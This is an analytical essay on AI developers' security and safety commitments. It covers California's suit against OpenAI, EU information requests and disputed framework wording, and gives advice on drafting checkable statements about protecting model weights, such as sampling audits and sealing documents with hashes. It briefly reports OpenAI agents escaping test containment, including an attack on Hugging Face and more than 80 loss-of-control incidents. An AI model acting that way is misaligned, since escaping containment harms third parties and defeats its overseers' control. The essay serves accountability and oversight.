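Some of the assurances in the complaint are easier to test than others. "Appropriate safeguards" is the kind of general phrase that the judge in the SolarWinds case thought no reasonable investor would rely on. A statement that test environments can contain the models inside them is specific enough to test, and the July attack is evidence against it. If a California court made a similar distinction, the state's best evidence would be OpenAI's most specific statements. Much will depend on OpenAI's exact words, which the complaint's introduction mostly paraphrases.

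The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a public nuisance law, but not SB 53. Press accounts describe the same two claims. Because the Unfair Competition Law can be used against conduct that breaks another statute, the state could in principle bring a breach of SB 53 into the case, but nothing in the introduction or the press accounts indicates that it has.

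Bonta's office hasn't publicly explained the choice of law, as far as the coverage shows. One plausible reason is that SB 53's bans on false statements are tied to catastrophic risk and the developer's framework, while the Unfair Competition Law covers misleading statements about any part of a business. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and would be hard to fit into SB 53's definitions. OpenAI also seemed to see a gap, since in August it asked for the law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, and quoted an expert who thought tougher rules might also help the company keep its lead over competitors.

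The older law carries much smaller fines. The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, compared with up to $1 million per violation under SB 53. With two named defendants, the state would have to prove 200 violations to match the maximum fine for one SB 53 violation. The state is also asking the court to make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it tests models, which could matter far more than the fines.

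The investigation has also shown that a regulator may learn little from a company even when it has the power to question it. California Attorney General Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI around the start of October, according to its *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

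This matters for statements at step 2 of the grid, which an insider, auditor or regulator could show to be false. If the state's account is right, even a regulator with a subpoena can be unable to check them. Staff may then be the better source, but the state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). SB 53 lets employees themselves sue over retaliation, as National Law Review notes.

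The claims in the case are still allegations. By December 2026, nearly a year after SB 53 took effect, no enforcement action under the act itself had been reported. Bonta's office says it is monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California's laws, so it could be conducting an investigation that it hasn't disclosed.

### The European Commission's questions

The European Commission sent its first requests for information about developers' security practices in late August 2026. A request isn't an accusation, and it doesn't show that any published statement was false.

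The European Commission can ask a company to put a number or a date on a phrase such as "regular review". The company also has a reason to check with its engineers before replying, because it risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer to a formal request. The public may not benefit directly, because the EU Code doesn't require a company to correct a vague public summary after giving the regulator a precise answer.

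### Failures that developers reported themselves

OpenAI has admitted several failures of its safeguards. According to NPR, it acknowledged after the Hugging Face attack that it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. This isn't an admission that it broke its published framework, and it doesn't concern theft of weights.

OpenAI also told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than it had disclosed publicly. Bonta called the Hugging Face incident "only one of 80 known incidents", which makes the others sound similar to it. IBTimes UK notes that the figure comes from OpenAI's own reports and doesn't mean there were 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

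On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents and promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", Reuters reported. Two months later, the state knew of incidents that the public didn't. OpenAI could reply that it was still reviewing them, and the quoted promise has no deadline. If OpenAI had promised to publish each incident within 30 days of finding it, the public could have compared dates once the total came out.

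OpenAI and other companies have often disclosed incidents weeks or months after they happened, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. Researchers could find those incidents because the agents had left traces on other people's websites. A lapse in the protection of weights, such as an unencrypted copy or an export with one approval instead of two, would usually leave no trace outside the company. No developer appears to have reported breaking a published clause about protecting weights.

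### Who got to say what the words meant

In both disputes over a framework, the developer defined the disputed terms around the time it had to apply them. Anthropic changed its definition of which insiders counted eight days before it announced that it met the standard. OpenAI used the report released with its model to explain when its safeguards applied, which was the point in dispute for that model. Both developers may have been honestly stating what they had always meant, but a reader relying on the earlier text could not have known that. No outside body has ruled on either interpretation.

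Both companies also applied their stricter rules as a precaution, without having established that the model had crossed the threshold. This is good practice, since waiting for proof could mean acting too late, but it makes it unclear whether the rules were binding. A developer could remove that doubt by stating that once it treats a model as dangerous, it must apply every safeguard required for that rating.

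The frameworks already allowed OpenAI and Anthropic to lower their safeguards if a rival went ahead without comparable protections, according to passages quoted in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. OpenAI said it would do this only if it publicly acknowledged the change, kept its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shared information to support that claim. Anthropic said it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

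Neither company used one of those clauses in these disputes. Doing so would have been easy to notice, and the public could have checked whether the company met the conditions. Instead, Anthropic changed a footnote and OpenAI offered an interpretation, and neither step required the company to say it was lowering its safeguards.

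## How to write a security statement that can be checked without helping attackers

Anthropic and OpenAI could each decide what a disputed clause meant when they had to apply it, because the published text was ambiguous. A developer can prevent most of this ambiguity by stating some specific points in advance, and few of these would help a thief.

### The parts of a statement that can fail

Here is an invented statement about encryption:

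> As of 1 March 2027, we use AES-256 to encrypt every stored copy of the weights of every model we rate High. This includes copies saved during training or held by cloud partners, but not copies loaded into a server's working memory. One unencrypted stored copy on that date would make this statement false.

| Part | Question it answers | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights and copies | Which models, and which copies of them? | Models rated High, with training copies and partners' copies |
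| Attacker | Who should fail, and with what resources? | None, because this is a control statement |
| Safeguard or result | What is in place, or what should happen? | AES-256 encryption |
| Share of systems | All of them, or how many? | Every stored copy |
| Date | When was it true? | 1 March 2027 |
| Exceptions | What doesn't count? | Copies in working memory |
| Failure | What event would show it false? | One unencrypted stored copy |

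A control statement can do without an attacker, but an outcome statement can't. The other parts are nearly always worth including.

Even careful authors can easily misstate which models a security commitment covers. The summary of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample text for developers to adapt, requires developers to secure the weights of models "not inferior" to at least one model that anyone can download. The body requires this only for models that match or exceed all downloadable models. The summary therefore covers a model that is better than some downloadable models and worse than others, but the body does not. The body is closer to the EU Code, but a developer that copied both passages would publish two different promises.

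A developer that can't honestly say a protection covers every copy of the weights can give a percentage, as long as it says what the percentage is of. If its registry lists 400 copies and 380 are encrypted, the share is 95%, but that figure leaves out any copy missing from the registry. An auditor would also have to search the storage for unlisted copies.

Auditors can test a claim about "every" case by checking a random sample. Suppose two people must approve each export of weights, but one export in twenty had only one approval. An auditor who picked 59 exports at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one bad one, since 1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 0.95. Sampling works only for exports that left a record.

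A security statement should list every exception it allows. An auditor can decide whether a particular lapse was allowed under "except in an emergency declared by the head of security", whereas "where feasible" leaves that decision to the developer.

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires signatories to tell the AI Office the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which their case for accepting a model's risk would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, they must update their Model Report. The rule covers the overall risk from a model, and signatories don't have to make the conditions public. But a developer could follow this precedent by publishing a similar condition for security, such as "our assessment assumes that fewer than 100 people can export weights, and we will withdraw it if the number reaches 100".

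### Three hedged clauses rewritten

The original statements below are adapted from published wording, and the rewritten versions are invented. Step numbers refer to the grid, which runs from step 1 (the public could refute the statement) to step 4 (nobody could).

The August 2025 edition of METR's sample text contains the promise "we will implement strong security mitigations". A developer could replace it with several narrower statements, of which this might be one:

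> As of 1 March 2027, our registry lists every device that stores weights of a model we rate High, including devices at cloud partners. Twice a year, an outside firm compares the registry with a scan of our storage. One unlisted device would make this statement false.

This version is on step 2, because the firm or a member of staff could find an unlisted device. It covers much less than "strong security mitigations" seems to, since a developer could list every device in the registry and still protect them badly. A developer therefore usually has to replace one vague sentence with five or six precise ones.

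OpenAI writes that the granting of access "may be monitored and logged". A firmer version would be:

> From 1 March 2027, our systems will log every grant of access to the weights of a High model, and no grant will take effect until a second employee approves it. In an emergency, the head of security may grant access for up to 24 hours without a second approval. We will publish the number of emergency grants by 31 January each year.

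An auditor could compare the accounts that currently have access with the log, and an account with no matching entry would refute the statement. That part of the statement is on step 2. The yearly number is on step 1 because anyone can see whether it was published on time. Only insiders could tell whether it was accurate.

xAI describes a Security Goal listing the attackers its defences are "designed to protect against". To turn this into a testable outcome, a developer has to say what kind of test it would accept:

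> Each year, an outside firm that we name gives ten experienced professionals three months and a budget of €1 million to try to copy out a decoy file that we store exactly as we store weights. They make one attempt from outside and one from an ordinary engineer's account. If they get the file out, our defences have failed against this class of attacker. We will publish the result within six months of the test.

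The team matches the Code's description of a non-state attacker and also makes an attempt from inside. The outcome is on step 2, and whether the result was published on time is on step 1. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, *AI Lab Watch* similarly asked for statements like "we got competent red-teamers to try attack X and they failed", and wanted developers to say which attackers they don't plan to stop.

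Passing the test would be modest evidence of security. By the arithmetic used earlier for repeated attacks, one failed attack is consistent, at 95% confidence, with attackers succeeding as much as 95% of the time. The test is more useful for what failing it would reveal, and for getting developers into the habit of publishing failures.

### Why a lawyer would keep the vague version

A developer's lawyers could reasonably object to all three rewrites. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework, so each rewrite creates a way to break the law that the original didn't.

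Suppose a precise clause creates a 5% chance each year that the state will discover a lapse and impose the maximum penalty of $1 million. The expected cost of $50,000 a year is trivial for a large developer, but a vague clause costs nothing, and a precise one also risks bad publicity and other lawsuits. So a rational legal department prefers vague wording such as "appropriate measures", even when the company's security is excellent.

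SB 53's ban on misleading statements does little to make vague wording risky, because a court following the SolarWinds ruling would be most likely to excuse the vaguest sentences.

A developer can limit its legal exposure by choosing how it words its statement. "As of 1 March 2027, we encrypt every stored copy" describes a single day, so it remains true even if encryption lapses in April. If it was wrong in March because of an honest and reasonable mistake, SB 53's good-faith exception may protect the developer. "We will always encrypt every stored copy" is a continuing promise, and SB 53's duty to comply has no exception for honest mistakes. A court might still read a dated description in a framework as a continuing commitment. Readers also learn nothing about April from the March statement, so the developer would need to renew it every few months.

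This drafting advice reduces the drawbacks of being precise but doesn't give developers any benefit from it. Legislators could create one, for example by waiving the penalty for a lapse that a developer finds itself, reports and fixes within 30 days. Large customers, insurers or governments could also ask for precise statements before signing a contract. Until one of these happens, the developers who could say the most about their security will still have a reason not to.

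### Kerckhoffs's principle and its limits

The other common reason for vagueness is that details help attackers. Cryptographers have argued about this since the nineteenth century. In an 1883 essay on military ciphers, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs held that only a cipher's key should need to stay secret, and that the rest of the system should be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble.

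He reasoned that an army can replace a captured key in minutes, but replacing a whole system means retraining everyone who uses it. Modern encryption follows the same rule. The full design of AES is public, and a thief who knows that a developer uses AES-256 still faces 2^256 possible keys. Publication also lets outside experts look for flaws, so a design that has survived years of public attack deserves more trust than a secret one.

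Developers therefore lose nothing by naming a standard encryption method. Kerckhoffs wanted a system to stay secure even if its design was disclosed, but he didn't tell armies to publish their designs. Designers should assume that the enemy will learn the design, but they can still make it hard to obtain.

A company's network also differs from a cipher because its weaknesses are spread across old software, overworked staff and forgotten accounts, so the company can't fix them all just by changing a key. If a thief learns that a certain server runs an outdated program, the thief can look up its known flaws the same day, while the company may need weeks to replace it. In that case, secrecy does give the company more time to fix the problem.

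For each detail, a developer can ask how much work it would save a thief and how quickly the developer could change it if it leaked. Naming AES-256 as the encryption method saves a thief no work, and the developer wouldn't need to change it. Revealing the location of an unpatched server could save a thief months of searching, and the danger lasts until somebody patches it.

### What to publish and what to seal

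| Detail | What a thief would gain | Where it belongs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Class of attacker that the defences should stop | Little, since capable attackers make their own estimate | Public |
| Number of people who can reach the weights, as a band such as 50 to 99 | No names and no roles | Public |
| Frequency and length of test attacks | Little, unless the exact dates are known | Public, with dates sealed |
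| Name of the assessor and scope of its work | A second organisation to attack | Public, in general terms |
| Dated statement that the developer knows of no theft | Confirmation that an earlier theft went unnoticed | Public |
| Promise to disclose a theft | Nothing | Public |
| Speed limit on data leaving the system | The speed at which to copy unnoticed | Sealed, with a minimum copying time in public |
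| Network layout | A route to the weights | Sealed |
| Product versions | A list of known flaws to try | Sealed |
| Unrepaired weaknesses | A way in | Sealed until repaired |

METR has published this sort of information about itself. It isn't a frontier developer, but it tests models before release and handles developers' confidential information, so it has secrets that other people want. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) states that METR's central login system permits only FIDO2, a standard in which a device proves the user's identity with a cryptographic key, so there is no password to steal. According to METR, staff can run only approved software on its computers, and an alert that nobody resolves within 12 hours goes to someone more senior or to another team. METR also says that it conducts security tests and audits at least once a year, and that the description was accurate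 as of 17 February 2026.

One login with a password alone would refute the claim about FIDO2, and METR evidently judged that publishing the claim was safe. The post names some products, such as Slack and Chrome, but no versions. METR says that "most" services are limited to approved devices but doesn't list the others, which is reasonable because a list of the least protected services would help an attacker. Frontier weights would attract stronger attackers than METR does, so a developer might sensibly publish somewhat less.

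Naming an assessor is risky because it tells attackers who holds files describing the developer's weaknesses. Attackers do target organisations like these. On 31 August 2026, METR (2026) disclosed that outsiders had tried to get into its systems twice that year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run publicly available models. After investigating with its security consultants, METR believed that nobody had accessed sensitive information in either incident. The public still needs the assessor's name to judge whether it is competent and independent, but the assessor should leave its detailed findings on the developer's premises where it can.

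METR published those incidents because it thought others would benefit from seeing what such attacks look like. It took about five months to publish the March theft, and readers can't tell whether that was late because there was no deadline. A developer's promise to disclose a theft should include a deadline, such as 60 days after it confirms the theft. The promise should also say whether police or a national security agency can ask for a delay, and for how long, so that disclosure can't be put off indefinitely.

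A statement that a developer knows of no theft should come with a detection rate. The developer could add, for example, that testers tried to copy a decoy file 40 times that year and set off an alarm 34 times. Readers could then better judge how likely the developer is to notice a theft, and the developer would keep the six undetected routes secret until it had blocked them. If the developer publishes the statement every quarter, a missing one is also informative, because readers will ask why.

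Another objection to published numbers is that people start managing the number instead of the thing it measures. A developer that reports 50 to 99 people with access could give ten engineers one shared account and count it once, or move the work to automated accounts, which a count of people leaves out. Either change would lower the figure without making the weights safer. In the EU's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs said they tried to avoid unnecessary proxy metrics so that companies couldn't satisfy the measures while evading their purpose.

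Published security figures are harder to game when each is paired with another that would expose the manipulation. For example, a statement can give the number of people with access alongside the number of automated accounts and a ban on shared ones, and the frequency of test attacks alongside the number of working days spent on them. An assessor can also choose which figures to examine closely each year without warning the company. A determined company can still find a way around any pair of figures, but replacing them with an adjective like "robust" would make the statement even easier to satisfy.

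### Sealing a document with a hash

If a developer keeps its full list of controls private, it could quietly rewrite the list after an incident and show an investigator the improved version. A cryptographic hash of the list prevents this. A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length string. SHA-256, the most widely used, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the file.

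A developer could use it like this:

1. It writes a full control document, with the network layout, the products in use, the exact number of people with access and the definitions of any disputed terms.
2. It adds a long random number to the end of the file.
3. It runs the file through SHA-256 and prints the resulting 64 characters in its public framework, with the date and the version number of the document.
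4. It asks an independent archive to store a copy of that public page, so that it can't replace the string later.
5. It keeps the original file without altering it. Even saving it again in another format would change the hash.
6. When a dispute arises, it hands the file to an auditor or regulator, who runs SHA-256 and compares the result with the published string.

The random number in step 2 matters because some sealed facts are easy to guess. If a file contained only the sentence "137 people can export weights", an outsider could hash the same sentence with every number from 1 to 10,000 and see which hash matched the published one. With 256 random bits added to the file, the outsider would have to guess those as well.

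If the strings match, the auditor knows that this exact text existed when the developer published the hash. No computer could make nearly enough attempts for the developer to cheat. Finding a different file with the same hash afterwards would take about 2^256 attempts, and preparing two files with the same hash in advance, one harmless and one damaging, would take about 2^128.

The hash doesn't show that the text is true, that the document is complete, that the developer will agree to open it, or that no other sealed document exists. A developer could seal the sentence "we encrypt every copy" when it encrypts none, and the hash would still match. A dishonest developer could also seal two contradictory documents, publish their hashes in different places and later open whichever suited it. Numbering the documents and listing every hash on one page makes this visible.

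Somebody has to compare the document with the developer's systems to learn whether it is accurate. An assessor could do this soon after the developer seals the document, then sign a short public statement such as "on 10 March 2027 we tested 40 of the controls in document 7 and found 39 in place". The public would learn the result, the details would stay private, and neither the developer nor the assessor could later claim that document 7 contained something else.

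A developer can also hash each clause separately, with its own random number, and reveal only the clause in dispute. If Anthropic had sealed a definition of "systems that process model weights" when it published version 2.2 of its policy, an auditor could later have confirmed how many employees the footnote's exclusion covered at the time, without publishing a map of the systems. If OpenAI had sealed a note on its safeguards clause when it published its framework in April 2025, the note could have settled whether the company had always meant the clause to require long-range autonomy.

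Developers in Europe have less need for hashes because they already give the AI Office the full text. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI*, they must also share any available reports from outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. They can send all this through a secure channel that the office chooses, and for their most capable models they must normally update it at least every six months. California only requires developers to keep the text they redact for five years, and a published hash would let an investigator confirm that the kept text is the original.

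In its sample text, METR also suggests that a developer share everything it redacted with an independent expert, who would comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. Anthropic did something close to this in the summer of 2025, when it gave METR all the redacted text from a report on the risk of sabotage by its models and asked for METR's view. An expert who has read the redacted text can say whether it needed to be secret or was only embarrassing to the company.

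### How METR's template changed

METR published three editions of its sample text in 2025. The central sentence on weight security became looser in the second edition and firmer again in the third.

| | April 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline for security | "At least the RAND SL3 security goal" | "Strong security mitigations" | "At least RAND SL3 security mitigations" |
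| Controls | Examples to edit, such as a registry of devices and 256-bit encryption | Objectives, such as tracking all copies | Links to outside resources |
| Outside review of security | Regular, as an example | To check that mitigations work, if in-house expertise is inadequate | Sought from independent experts |

The April edition of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* drew mainly on the third draft of the EU Code. METR presents SL3 as a requirement in the summary, but writes in the body only that the developer's approach "aims to" meet SL3. A company that copied the body would have promised less than the summary suggested.

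In August, METR removed SL3 from the general promise. The developer would now design its measures to uphold a list of objectives "and/or industry best practices, like RAND's SL3 and RAND's SL4". Because of the words "and/or" and "like", almost any security programme would qualify. METR kept SL3 in the passages on particular dangers, such as models that could help people make biological weapons. For models that could automate AI research, it lowered the April requirement of SL4 or higher to SL3 "or higher".

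According to its changelog, METR issued the August edition to match the final version of the Code. The changelog lists the resulting changes, including the removal of references to ISO 27001 and two other security standards, and less demanding rules on public transparency. It doesn't mention the SL3 baseline, but the same reason probably applies there, because the final Code doesn't require any RAND level.

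The November edition restored the baseline. METR says it revised the text to follow the Code more closely and to cover SB 53, but again doesn't comment on SL3. The looser wording lasted about three months, so anyone who cites the August text as evidence that METR lowered its standard is citing a superseded edition.

The restored sentence also differs slightly from the original. In the April version, a developer aims to meet the SL3 "goal", which is an outcome. In the November version, it "will implement" SL3 "mitigations", which most naturally means the measures on RAND's list, so the statement moves to step 2. But METR also replaced its own list of security measures with links to outside resources, so a developer using the template would have to supply the list to audit against.

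The sample texts don't show what METR thinks developers should do. METR's *Published company policies* describes them as illustrative, and the November edition adds that METR doesn't believe the text would reduce risks to acceptable levels. But companies under time pressure reuse sample wording, so an "and/or" in a template can end up in several frameworks at once.

### Controls that go out of date

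A developer that follows this advice will publish specific controls, some of which will become obsolete. The chairs who wrote the third draft of the Code had the same concern about its measures. They wanted them to be specific enough for companies to know how to comply but flexible enough to update quickly, and proposed that the Code refer to sources that change over time, such as technical standards and incident databases.

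A security statement is easier to check if it names the edition and date of the guidance it follows. A promise to follow "current" guidance stays up to date, but the developer's obligations change whenever somebody else edits the document, and an auditor has to work out which edition applied on the day of a lapse. In any year, an auditor can test a statement such as "We meet every requirement of the edition in force on 1 March 2027, and will adopt a new edition within 12 months."

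A developer can best present its controls by promising a narrow result and describing the current method separately. The promise "No one person can export the weights of a High model" doesn't depend on any product, so it doesn't go out of date. The developer can add that, as of a given date, it keeps this promise by requiring two people to approve each export with hardware tokens. It may then replace the tokens with anything that preserves the result, as long as it publishes the change within 30 days. After each replacement, testers can cooperate fully with one employee and check whether that person can get a copy out without help from any other employee.

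The same reply is weak when the result is broad. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* proposed recognising alternative methods where a company could demonstrate "equal or superior safety outcomes". If the claim is that criminal gangs can't steal the weights, nobody can show that new defences are equal to the old ones, because by Herley's argument nobody can observe how secure either set is. A developer that wants the freedom to change its methods therefore has to break the broad claim into results small enough to test.
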